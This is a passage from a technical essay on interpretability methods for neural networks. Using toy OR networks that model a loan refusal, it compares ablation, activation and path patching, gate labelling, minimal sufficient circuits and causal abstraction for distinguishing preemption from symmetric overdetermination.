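A unit's activity can also be misleading. The unit may copy *B* accurately while nothing downstream uses the copy, or it may be active on every input, so that we learn little from its activity on this one. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found twelve such always-active neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, when testing it on countries' capitals. Their typical activation was 2.53, and it typically varied by only 0.12 between questions.

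Zeroing *h*₁ and recomputing the network is more informative if one reads *h*₂, which might respond, as well as the output. In the preempting network, *h*₂ rises from 0 to 1, which shows that *h*₁ was suppressing it. In the symmetric network, *h*₂ stays at 1. The dead unit stays at 0.

### Patching values between runs

Researchers working on language models often prefer to replace a component's activation with the value it takes on another input, a procedure described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024). To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", they run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite one component's activation with its saved value, and check whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, overwriting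 a component that only registers that the text is in English or about a place should not shift the answer.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the standard definition of patching, in which the rest of the network runs as usual after the overwriting. Recomputing is therefore the default, so patching *h*₁ with its value from (0,0) is the same experiment as zeroing it and letting *h*₂ respond.

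Path patching changes only what one component passes to another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) sets out a version for attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words:

1. Run the model on the original input and on a new one, saving all activations.
2. Run it again on the original input, with the sending head set to its new value and all other heads frozen at their original ones.
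3. Record what the receiving component would compute in that run.
4. Run the model on the original input a last time, with only the receiver changed to the recorded value.

Taking *h*₁ as the sender and the output as the receiver has the same effect as cutting the connection between them, provided the procedure freezes *h*₂. The procedure freezes attention heads but recomputes the MLPs, the layers of neurons between the heads. If *h*₂ were a neuron in an MLP, it would switch on during step 2, the output would stay at 1, and the preempting network would look symmetric. *AtP* (2024), by contrast, describes a direct effect as one measured with every intermediate component held fixed.

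Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of paths by giving each reader of a component its own copy. The preempting network then takes *A* twice:

*o* = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(*A*′) − ReLU(*B* − ReLU(*A*″)))

Here *A*′ feeds the output through *h*₁, and *A*″ only inhibits *h*₂. At (1,1), setting *A*′ to 0 and leaving *A*″ at 1 gives an output of 0. Setting both to 0 gives an output of 1 again, because *h*₂ is no longer inhibited.

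The same formula shows that an ablation test can credit an inactive path. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score a hypothesis about which paths matter by changing all the other paths and checking that the output stays the same. Suppose the hypothesis is that only the path from *B* matters, and the other paths are given (0,0). That sets *A*′ and *A*″ to 0, *h*₂ switches on, and the output stays at 1. The hypothesis gets a perfect score in the preempting network, even though the path from *B* did nothing there. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that their score measures sufficiency and not completeness. In a majority vote among identical voters, for example, any majority would pass. But the members of any such majority did vote, whereas the path from *B* was inactive until the other paths were changed.

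### Noising and denoising

Patching can go in either direction between a clean run, which shows the behaviour, and a corrupted run, which doesn't. Noising puts corrupted values into the clean run to find what breaks the behaviour. Denoising puts clean values into the corrupted run to find what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric. If a component needs two inputs together, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one does not restore it. If either input is enough, noising one has no effect and denoising one restores the behaviour.

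For Alice's refusal, the clean input is (1,1) and the corrupted input must be (0,0), because she is still refused if only one feature changes. Noising *h*₁ or *h*₂ repeats the zeroing experiments and has no effect in either network. Denoising *h*₁ produces a refusal in both networks. Denoising *h*₂ produces a refusal in the symmetric network, where its clean value is 1, but has no effect in the preempting network, where its clean value is 0.

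So denoising separates the pair, even though later units recompute and we look only at the output, because the value it inserts differs between the two networks. Copying *h*₂'s clean value into another run is a way of reading that value, and the output also shows whether it was enough to matter. If we instead set *h*₂ to 1 on (0,0) whatever its clean value was, both networks would output a refusal, which would show that *h*₂ can produce a refusal but not what it did in Alice's case.

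The choice of inserted value matters in real models too. Zeroing Yavuz's twelve neurons cut the model's margin, the gap between its scores for the right and wrong answers, by 27%, while zeroing random neurons barely changed it. Replacing the twelve neurons' values instead with those from other questions about capitals changed almost nothing. The model relied on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, but there was no sign that they carried the answer to any particular question.

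Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues saw a similar contrast in the language model GPT-2 small. Given prompts ending in a number and a hyphen, the model continued with another number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the input of one attention head lowered this to 82.5%, but patching in a different number left it nearly unchanged at 88.0%. The head may help detect that a number is present without affecting which number comes next.

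Zeroing and averaging sometimes agree. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared them on whole circuits, the parts of a network that researchers claim carry out a given behaviour, and the resulting drops in accuracy correlated at 0.90 to 0.97. This is reassuring for large groups of components, but less so for two units.

### Whether ablation finds the preempting component

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that ablating components one at a time systematically misses redundant causes. Suppose two neurons each push a third close to its maximum. When both are active, removing either one lowers the third only slightly, so neither appears to matter. Mueller expects this to happen often, since engineers can prune a trained network, or train a smaller one to imitate it, with little loss. Training may also encourage redundancy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026)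 reports that, on hierarchical data, the usual training procedure spreads predictive power over several components, so others can compensate for the loss of one. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the general point that an unchanged output may not show that the ablated component had no role.

Mueller holds that in cases of preemption, simple ablation would discover the preempting component, though not the one it preempts. The preempting network is a counterexample, because when *h*₁ is zeroed, *h*₂ recomputes and compensates fully, leaving the output at 1. Mueller's own illustration has the same problem, since if Suzy's rock is stopped, Billy's breaks the bottle instead.

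The claim does hold when the backup compensates only partly. If we multiply *h*₂'s contribution by some *r* between 0 and 1, zeroing *h*₁ lowers the output from 1 to *r*. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of language models in which backups made up for about 70% of the loss, and they consider the remaining 30% large enough to notice. But a bank that refuses at 0.5 or above would still refuse Alice at 0.7, so anyone who recorded only the decisions would miss *h*₁. If we freeze *h*₂ while zeroing *h*₁, the output falls to 0 whatever *r* is. The gap between the frozen and recomputed outputs is *r*, so running both experiments measures how much the backup compensates.

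Finding *h*₂ takes a second ablation. Mueller suggests removing the component already found and looking for others that have become important. Gong and colleagues score this as the growth in a component's ablation effect once the known components are gone. In the preempting network, zeroing *h*₂ has no effect while *h*₁ is working but removes the refusal when *h*₁ isn't. Zeroing the dead unit has no effect in either case. But *h*₂ behaves the same way in the symmetric network, so the score identifies *h*₂ without showing whether it was already working before *h*₁ was removed.

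A follow-up experiment by Gong and colleagues comes closer to separating the two patterns. They removed the known components in GPT-2 small and froze the high-scoring ones at their original outputs, and the model's preference for the right answer fell sharply. The preempting network's output would also fall under this ablation, whereas the symmetric network's output would not change, because *h*₂ would be frozen at 1.

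Symmetric overdetermination is harder to find because no single ablation gives a starting point. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, and redundant sets may be larger than pairs. Mueller suggests injecting high activations into inactive components, which takes less compute. On (0,0), this would find both hidden units in each OR network, one at a time, but would not distinguish the two networks. In 2024 Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of symmetric overdetermination in a large language model, and thought that components that look redundant usually just add their effects.

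### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses both directions of patching to look for redundancy in real circuits. It breaks circuits down into gates, in which one component receives signals from others. An AND gate needs all its senders, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums their contributions. The paper's toy OR gate computes 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), as does the output unit of the OR networks.

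Noising finds every connection into an AND or ADDER gate, and denoising finds every connection into an OR or ADDER gate. Chen and colleagues therefore search for a circuit with each method and compare the results. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do.

They tried this on GPT-2 small with three tasks. In one, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The others involve choosing a plausible end year for a war and making a pronoun agree with its noun. They used three search methods:

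- ACDC removes connections one at a time, and makes a removal permanent if the output barely changes.
- EAP estimates the effects of all connections at once from the slopes of the output.
- Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep.

The labels predicted what further ablations would do. In AND gates, removing one connection did about as much damage as removing two. In OR gates, removing one did little damage. In ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The OR gates also made functional sense, since nearly all of them joined senders that do the same job, while AND gates joined senders that do different jobs.

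Searching in both directions also gave more stable circuits. Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits from different random seeds and counted the connections on which each pair of circuits disagreed. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the Mary and John task, noising alone produced more disagreements per pair than the combined search did, about 22 more with ACDC, 90 more with Edge Pruning and 5 more with EAP. This fits their explanation, because under noising ACDC and Edge Pruning keep one connection of an OR gate more or less at random, while EAP consistently misses them all.

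Removing a combined circuit also damaged the model more than removing a noising circuit of the same size. However, the two kinds of circuit reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well when run in isolation. Chen and colleagues concede that their contribution is largely theoretical.

Applied to Alice's refusal, with (0,0) as the corrupted input, the labels come out as follows when we test one connection at a time:

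| Network | Connection | Does noising remove the refusal? | Does denoising produce one? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| symmetric | *h*₁ to *o* | no | yes | OR |
| symmetric | *h*₂ to *o* | no | yes | OR |
| preempting | *h*₁ to *o* | yes | yes | ADDER |
| preempting | *h*₂ to *o* | no | no | none |

The scheme correctly labels the symmetric network an OR gate. In the preempting network, it labels *h*₁ as a component that adds its share and leaves *h*₂ unlabelled, like the dead unit. The results separate the two networks, but the scheme has no label for preemption. If someone deleted *h*₁ because it was the only labelled unit, the network would still refuse Alice because of *h*₂. *CLUE* (2025), a method for making language models forget chosen material, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) have since adopted the same three gates.

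Chen and colleagues describe the senders in GPT-2's OR gates as backups or as interchangeable. The OR pair suggests that "interchangeable" is the better description. A fully dormant backup gets no label, so an OR label points to senders that were active in the clean run and individually sufficient, the pattern Mueller had not seen demonstrated. This evidence is indirect because a half-silenced backup can also get the label. If *w* were 0.5, *h*₂ would be 0.5 on (1,1), and denoising it would raise the output halfway.

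The search method can change the labels. In the symmetric network, ACDC under noising removes whichever connection it tests first and keeps the other. The kept connection appears in both searches and is labeled ADDER, while the removed one is labeled OR. Reversing the order swaps the labels. The order makes no difference in the preempting network, so repeating the search in another order is a quick extra check. EAP would instead mislabel a connection in the preempting network. The sum there is exactly 1, at the corner of the output unit's activation function, where software sets the slope to 0. EAP would therefore estimate that noising *h*₁ has no effect and label its connection OR.

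### A test procedure

When two components could each have produced an outcome, these steps test whether both did or one preempted the other. Different mistakes in the steps bias the test toward different conclusions.

1. Choose a comparison input on which the outcome is absent, and record every activation on both inputs. For Alice this is (0,0). With (0,1), both runs end in refusal, and patching whole units from one to the other misses both causes.
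2. Ablate the candidates separately and then together, letting everything else recompute. If only the joint ablation removes the outcome, they are redundant. Stopping here gives a dormant backup credit for an outcome it had no part in, so preemption passes for overdetermination. If there is only one candidate, remove it and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four models and found no compact backup, but points out that a backup spread over many connections could have escaped the search.
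3. Cut each candidate's connection to the output while freezing all the other units. If one cut removes the outcome and the other doesn't, the first candidate produced it and the second was idle. If neither does but cutting both does, both were at work. Freezing too few units makes preemption look like overdetermination, because a backup that is free to respond restores the output. Inserting a value that the network never produces can have the opposite result, because the output may fall from general damage.
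4. To check for such damage, zero the suspected preempting component again and unfreeze only the suspected backup. Its activation should rise and the outcome should return. If the outcome stays away, the backup does not account for the redundancy by itself, and a verdict of preemption would be premature.
5. Repeat the cuts with zero, an average and a value from another input, and on randomly chosen components. An average can preserve enough of the signal to hide a real cause, whereas zero can make a component that is merely always on look like a cause of this particular outcome.

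## Minimal sufficient sets of internal components

Abductive explanations concern only input features, so they could not distinguish the two OR networks. An obvious fix is to apply the same logic to a network's internal components and look for a smallest set of units that preserves the decision when all the others are removed. Interpretability researchers already search for such circuits, usually by removing components and testing what remains on sample inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces the sampling with a network verifier, the same kind of program that computes abductive explanations. This method gives the same answer for both OR networks when the components are units, and answers with an easily missed difference when they are connections.

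### Circuits that hold over a whole region

Hadad and colleagues count any subset of a network's components as a circuit. To run a circuit, one fixes every component outside it at some value, such as zero, and lets the components inside compute as usual. The circuit is faithful if its output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's output. They define two stronger forms of faithfulness:

- An input-robust circuit is faithful on every input in a region, such as all images within a distance ε of a given image.
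- A patching-robust circuit is faithful on a given input whichever values the removed components take, as long as some input in a region would produce those values.

They test either property by joining the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, then using the verifier to check whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than δ.

The experiments covered four image networks. The components were neurons for MNIST (handwritten digits) and filters, which each detect one small pattern across an image, for CIFAR-10 (everyday objects), GTSRB (traffic signs) and TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft). A greedy search started from the full network and removed one component at a time, provided the rest stayed faithful. One version checked faithfulness on a batch of three images, and the other used the verifier to check the whole region around them. The table gives averages.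 "Robust" is the share of sampled circuits that were later verified as faithful throughout the region.

| Network | Components | Sampled circuit | Robust | Certified circuit | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The sampled search took about 0.3 seconds or less. Certification therefore takes thousands of times more computation but adds at most about three components. Most of the circuits found by sampling fail on some input very close to the images used to find them.

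The patching test compared three ways of treating the removed components during the search: setting them to zero, setting them to their averages, and having the verifier cover every value in range.

| Network | Zero: size, robust | Average: size, robust | Certified: size, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20.0, 58% | 19.2, 56% | 17.0, 715 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1, 46% | 64.1, 33% | 65.6, 5,409 s |
| GTSRB | 32.6, 38% | 33.4, 41% | 34.3, 2,907 s |
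| TaxiNet | 5.8, 57% | 5.4, 63% | 5.4, 176 s |

These robustness figures exclude cases where the verifier timed out, which were 31% of the total for CIFAR-10. The certified CIFAR-10 circuits also contain 66 of the 72 filters, so they do little to narrow down where the decision comes from.

### Four kinds of minimality

"Minimal" can mean several things for a circuit. Hadad and colleagues illustrate these meanings with a toy network that takes the XOR of six components, so it outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The components are *v*₁ = *x*₂, *v*₂ = *v*₃ = *x*₁, *v*₄ = *v*₅ = *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, and *v*₆ = 0. The equal pairs cancel, so the network outputs *x*₂.

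| Kind | What must break faithfulness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| quasi-minimal | removing some particular component | all six |
| locally minimal | removing any one component | {*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃} |
| subset-minimal | removing any group of components | {*v*₂, *v*₄} |
| cardinally minimal | (no faithful circuit has fewer components) | {*v*₁} |

The second example is not subset-minimal, because removing *v*₂ and *v*₃ together leaves *v*₁, which is faithful.

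Abductive explanations are minimal in the third sense, and one pass of the deletion algorithm finds them, because fixing more features never makes a sufficient set insufficient. Adding a component to a sufficient circuit, however, can make it insufficient, because the component's computed value replaces a zero and can change the output. For example, suppose a network computes ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) + *x* for *x* between 0 and 1, with each term as a component. Removing any one term changes the output, so a greedy search keeps all three, even though the last term alone is sufficient.

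Hadad and colleagues call a test of faithfulness monotonic if adding components to a faithful circuit always leaves it faithful. When the test is monotonic, the greedy search reaches a subset-minimal circuit. A blocking set is a set of components such that every circuit containing none of them is unfaithful. Faithful circuits and blocking sets are dual in the way that abductive and contrastive explanations are. A smallest set that shares a component with every blocking set is a smallest faithful circuit, and a smallest set that shares a component with every faithful circuit is a smallest blocking set. Chen and colleagues derive a similar result for their gates, where a smallest faithful circuit needs only one connection from each OR gate, but breaking the behaviour requires removing all of those connections.

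The duality gives a check on the greedy search. Hadad and colleagues collected blocking sets of up to three neurons for 50 MNIST images and computed a smallest hitting set for each image. The size of that set is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. Some greedy circuits matched the bound.

They prove that a test is monotonic if it requires both forms of robustness, the region for patched values contains the region for inputs, and the reachable activations are "closed under concatenation". The last condition means that if one input gives some components certain values and another input gives other components certain values, a single input can produce both sets of values together.

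That condition is very strict. In a fully connected network like the one for MNIST, the first layer's values determine the second layer's, so one cannot combine the first layer from one image with a different second layer from another. So the proof does not cover that network unless its later layers never vary. The test may still have been monotonic there in practice, and the lower bound's success is mild evidence that it was.

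The condition also fails in the preempting network, where *h*₁ and *h*₂ can each be 1 but never both at once. In the symmetric network, all four combinations of their values occur.

### The OR networks with units as components

Suppose the components are the hidden units, and removing a unit sets it to zero. Testing a circuit at (1,1) then means zeroing the units outside the circuit and recomputing those inside it. In both networks, Alice is still refused unless both units are zeroed. The minimal circuits are therefore {*h*₁} and {*h*₂} in both networks, and the only blocking set is {*h*₁, *h*₂}. In the preempting network, {*h*₂} qualifies only because removing *h*₁ switches *h*₂ on.

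The output is again the OR function, with "kept" in place of 1. Minimal circuits depend only on which sets of kept units produce a refusal. Those sets are the same in both networks, as are the features that produce a refusal.

The stronger guarantees don't distinguish the two networks either. On the other three inputs, *h*₁ alone outputs *A* and *h*₂ alone outputs *B* in both networks, so requiring faithfulness on more inputs cannot separate them. For inputs within ε of (1,1), with ε small, each single-unit circuit stays within ε of the full network's output, so a verifier with a tolerance of ε would certify all four circuits. Requiring robustness to patching also fails to separate the networks. If we keep *h*₂ in the preempting network, the network refuses whether we patch *h*₁ to 0, in which case *h*₂ produces the refusal, or to 1, in which case *h*₁ does.

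All this assumes that the kept units recompute their values, as in Hadad and colleagues' definitions. In their monotonicity proof, however, they hold the kept units at their values from the original run. This rule is another form of the freezing test. Under it, *h*₂ would stay at 0 in the preempting network, so {*h*₂} would not be sufficient.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers a similar tie in a network where two units copy a single input and the output is their OR. Either unit alone reproduces the network's behaviour, as do both together. Preferring small circuits still leaves two candidates, and because swapping the units changes nothing, no rule that treats them alike can choose between them. The paper suggests requiring that a circuit also predict the effect of intervening on a single unit.

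This remedy breaks the tie but doesn't reveal preemption. Zeroing *h*₁ doesn't change Alice's refusal in either OR network, but the circuit {*h*₁} predicts an approval. The circuit {*h*₂} makes the corresponding mistake when *h*₂ is zero. Only {*h*₁, *h*₂} predicts everything correctly, so it is selected for both networks, and the preempting network looks overdetermined.

A minimal sufficient set identifies components that could produce the decision, but they may not be the ones that did. When a search finds two such sets, both may have produced the decision in the original run, or one may have been inactive until the search removed the other.

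Searches have found several sufficient sets of components for the same behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports multiple circuits that replicate a model's behaviour with zero error, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* finds structurally different but interchangeable circuits in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Neither finding shows that all of the circuits were at work on any particular input.

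Yavuz reports a different kind of non-uniqueness that is easily confused with this one. Yavuz used questions that need two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets, overwriting the neurons in each subset with their values from the question for the first step alone. Across three small language models, overwriting all 12 made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba") in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to produce this preference.

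Those subsets overturn the right answer, so they resemble blocking sets more than circuits. If either of two separate groups can overturn "Scar", the answer depended on both, which is closer to fragility than to redundancy. Consistent with this, separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model preferred the right answer by a small margin, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the margin cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the exact split deserves little weight.

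### When the inhibition comes from elsewhere

The blindness in the preempting network arises because *h*₁ does two jobs, producing the refusal and silencing *h*₂. Suppose the input *A* silences *h*₂ directly instead:

- *h*₁ = ReLU(*A*)
- *h*₂ = ReLU(*B* − *A*)
- *o* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *h*₁ − *h*₂)

Every unit in this network has the same value as in the preempting network on every input of 0s and 1s. But if we remove *h*₁ at (1,1), *A* is still 1, *h*₂ stays at 0, and the output falls to 0. The only minimal circuit is {*h*₁}, which is also the smallest blocking set, so the method distinguishes this network from the symmetric one.

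The change in the answer is odd, because the same fact about Alice silenced *B* in the same way in both versions. The method finds the preemption only if removing the successful component leaves the inhibition intact. Someone examining a trained network can't choose how it is wired, so they can't rely on this condition being met.

### Connections as components

An analyst can choose what to count as a component, though. Suppose the components are the three connections that leave the hidden units: *h*₁→*o*, *h*₂→*o* and the inhibiting connection *h*₁→*h*₂. The connections from the inputs always stay in place, since *h*₁ can't inhibit *h*₂ without receiving *A*. A removed connection carries 0. In the symmetric network, *h*₁→*h*₂ has a weight of 0, so it has no effect.

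| Connections kept at (1,1) | *o*, symmetric | *o*, preempting |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| *h*₁→*h*₂ | 0 | 0 |
| *h*₁→*o* | 1 | 1 |
| *h*₂→*o* | 1 | 1 |
| *h*₁→*o*, *h*₂→*o* | 1 | 1 |
| *h*₁→*o*, *h*₁→*h*₂ | 1 | 1 |
| *h*₂→*o*, *h*₁→*h*₂ | 1 | **0** |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

In the preempting network, the path from *B* through *h*₂ produces a refusal by itself, but no longer does so once we add the inhibiting connection. Faithfulness is therefore not monotonic in this network, although it is in the symmetric one.

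The minimal circuits are still {*h*₁→*o*} and {*h*₂→*o*} in both networks. The networks differ in whether a larger circuit is faithful, which an algorithm that assumes monotonicity would not check. After certifying {*h*₂→*o*}, it would treat every circuit that contains it as faithful, and would be wrong about one of them.

The assumption also affects what a search returns. If a greedy search of the preempting network tries *h*₁→*h*₂ first, it can remove that connection and then *h*₁→*o*, leaving {*h*₂→*o*}, which carried no signal when the network refused Alice. Hadad and colleagues work backwards from the output. A search in that order would try both connections into *o* before the inhibiting one, and would return {*h*₁→*o*} whichever of the two it tried first. In the symmetric network, it would remove whichever it tried first and keep the other. Running the search twice, swapping the order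 of those two connections, would therefore distinguish the two networks.

The search based on blocking sets looks for sets whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness. These are exactly the blocking sets if the test is monotonic, but in the preempting network it is not. Removing *h*₁→*o* alone breaks faithfulness there, although {*h*₂→*o*} is a faithful circuit without it. The algorithm would record {*h*₁→*o*} as a blocking set, return {*h*₁→*o*} as the smallest circuit, and never find {*h*₂→*o*}. It would therefore miss one of the smallest circuits because it assumes monotonicity, though the circuit it returns is the correct account of Alice's refusal.

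A more principled repair is to apply the standard for abductive explanations, which requires a set of connections to guarantee the refusal no matter which of the others are removed. {*h*₂→*o*} then fails in the preempting network, because removing *h*₁→*o* while keeping *h*₁→*h*₂ eliminates the refusal. Only {*h*₁→*o*} passes there, while both single connections pass in the symmetric network. The test is also monotonic by construction, since adding a connection to a set only reduces the number of cases in which the set must guarantee the refusal.

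Patching-robustness is similar to this standard but weaker, because all the patched values must come from one run. Both connections out of *h*₁ carry the same number in any run. If the patch sets both to 0, *h*₂ produces the refusal, and if it sets both to 1, *h*₁ does, so {*h*₂→*o*} passes in the preempting network. It would fail with *h*₁→*o* at 0 and *h*₁→*h*₂ at 1, but no single run produces that combination, so closure under concatenation does not hold here either.

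A failure of monotonicity suggests preemption but does not prove it. In the network that computes ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) + *x*, the last term alone is a faithful circuit, and adding the subtracted term makes the circuit unfaithful, even though no unit silences another. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* similarly describes incomplete circuits that become complete when components are removed. When adding a component breaks a circuit, an analyst still has to check whether the component silenced the path or only subtracted from the output.

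### How hard circuits are to find

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) works out the worst-case difficulty of many such searches in ordinary layered networks, with neurons as the components. The table's last column gives the answers for Alice's refusal, which are the same for both OR networks.

| Question | For one input | For all inputs | Answer at (1,1) |
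|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most *k* units? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | yes, from *k* = 1 |
| Can removing at most *k* units change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard | yes, from *k* = 2 |
| Do some *k* units or fewer include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard | yes, from *k* = 2 |
| Does the output survive the removal of any *k* units or fewer from a chosen group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard | yes for *k* = 1, no for *k* = 2 |

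A proposed solution to an NP-complete question is easy to check, because one run can confirm that a circuit gives the right output on one input. Σ₂ᵖ-complete questions are a level harder, because even checking a proposed circuit requires searching all inputs for a counterexample. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a dataset often fail on other inputs.

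The search remains difficult even when restricted to shallow networks, and the optimisation version of the first question is intractable under every kind of approximation considered. Counting the sufficient circuits is also intractable in general, so it is hard to find out how many others exist besides the one discovered.

Quasi-minimal circuits are the main exception. For one input, a binary search finds a sufficient circuit and one unit whose removal breaks it. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC sometimes gives interesting results because it is well suited to this easier problem. The other units in a quasi-minimal circuit may be superfluous. In the OR networks, the search returns {*h*₁} or {*h*₂} depending on the order of the units.

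The fourth question in the table is the closest to redundancy. It is feasible to compute when the group of suspected components is small, because the exponential part of the running time depends on the group's size, not the network's. Adolfi and colleagues introduce it as a test of whether a behaviour is "over-determined or resilient", meaning that many circuits implement it and one can take over when another breaks. Both OR networks fit that description, so the answer would not distinguish them even with unlimited computing power.

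## How the choice of internal variables changes the verdict

Freezing *h*₂ distinguished the two OR networks only because *h*₂ was a variable in the causal model. An analyst can describe the same network just as accurately with other internal variables, and Halpern's definition may then give a different cause for Alice's refusal.

### Merged and rotated variables

The simplest change is to merge the hidden units into one variable *H*, whose value is the pair (*h*₁, *h*₂). In the preempting network at (1,1), *H* is (1,0). If we set *A* to 0, the network still refuses, whether we recompute *H*, which gives (0,1), or freeze it at (1,0). We can no longer freeze *h*₂ alone, so *A* is not a cause by itself. Setting both inputs to 0 makes *H* (0,0) and removes the refusal, so the cause is now {*A*, *B*}, as in the symmetric network.

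Merging removes an intervention, so it may look like an unfair trick. But the same thing happens with two new variables that lose no information:

- *u* = *h*₁ + *h*₂
- *v* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

Up to scale and sign, this rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The old values are easy to recover, since *h*₁ = (*u* + *v*)/2 and *h*₂ = (*u* − *v*)/2. The output is 1 − ReLU(1 − *u*), which depends only on *u*. The preempting network then behaves as follows:

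| Change at (1,1) | *u* | *v* | *o* |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *A* to 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| *A* to 0, *v* frozen | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *B* to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *A* and *B* to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Freezing *v* leaves the output unchanged, and freezing *u* keeps the refusal in place. The cause is again {*A*, *B*}. The problem is that freezing *v* cancels the change to *A*, whereas freezing *h*₂ isolated the direct path from *A* to the output. In the old units, with *A* at 0 and *v* frozen at 1, *h*₁ is (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and *h*₂ is 0, exactly as in the original run.

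Other variables produce the opposite mistake. In the symmetric network, we can keep *h*₁ but replace *h*₂ with the difference *d* = *h*₂ − *h*₁, so the sum that feeds the output is 2*h*₁ + *d*. At (1,1), *h*₁ is 1 and *d* is 0. Freezing *d* at 0 forces *h*₂ to equal *h*₁, so setting *A* to 0 makes the sum 0 and removes the refusal. Setting *B* to 0 never removes the refusal, whatever we freeze. With these variables, only *A* counts as a cause of the refusal, even though neither unit affects the other. If we instead keep *h*₂ and replace *h*₁ with *h*₁ − *h*₂, *B* is the only cause.

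| Internal variables | Cause at (1,1), symmetric | Cause at (1,1), preempting |
|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ and *h*₂ | {*A*, *B*} | *A* |
| *H* | {*A*, *B*} | {*A*, *B*} |
| *u* and *v* | {*A*, *B*} | {*A*, *B*} |
| *h*₁ and *d* | *A* | *A* |

Only the first row separates the networks.

Halpern's *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) warns that a modeller can abuse the choice of variables, and recommends variables that describe the mechanism, especially when there may be more than one. This advice works for the stone-throwing example, where everybody agrees on what a hit is, but it helps less with a network, because what counts as a separate mechanism is part of the dispute. *Causes and Explanations* concedes that the choice is ultimately subjective and depends on the model's purpose.

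Some philosophers want a theory of causation whose verdicts do not depend on the choice of variables. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* starts from a relation called production, which varies with the model, and weakens it to get a notion of causation that does not. This requires every model to also specify which values of its variables are defaults, and it is unclear what the defaults would be in a network.

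### Reasons to prefer some variables

The obvious argument for using *h*₁ and *h*₂ is that the ReLU acts on each of them separately. In the preempting network, the rotated variables are *u* = *A* + ReLU(*B* − *A*) and *v* = *A* − ReLU(*B* − *A*). The same ReLU appears in both equations, so it takes both variables to represent one event, *h*₂ staying off. Changing the weight *w* would change both equations, whereas with the original units it changes only the equation for *h*₂.

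*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) calls the general version of this view the privileged bases hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in individual neurons. The evidence for it is mostly indirect, such as unusually large activations that line up with single neurons. However, many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. A popular alternative, the linear representation hypothesis, holds that a network encodes a concept along some direction in the space of activations, and a single neuron is only one possible direction.

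Evidence from trained networks supports this alternative. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation, both "same" or both "different". Researchers could not match the steps of the expected algorithm (compare the first pair, compare the second, compare the results) to any sets of neurons, but they found the algorithm after rotating the activations of a hidden layer. The rotation revealed this network's structure, although the same kind of operation hid the preemption in the OR network. A rule of always using the original units would have missed that structure.

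### Causal abstraction

If neither neurons nor rotated directions are always the right variables, one can choose variables by experiment. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a complicated one. The analyst proposes a high-level algorithm, matches each of its variables to a part of the network, and checks whether interventions on the algorithm and on the network have matching effects.

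The usual check is an interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it takes on another input. It is activation patching with a prediction of what the output should be. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, hypothetically by adding the first two and then the third. The intermediate sum is 4 on the input (1, 3, 5) and 9 on (4, 5, 6). If we run the algorithm on (1, 3, 5) but replace the 4 with 9, it outputs 14. We then run the network on (1, 3, 5), replacing the suspected neuron's activation with its activation on (4, 5, 6). If the network also outputs 14, that is evidence that the neuron holds the intermediate sum. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps on which the network and algorithm agree.

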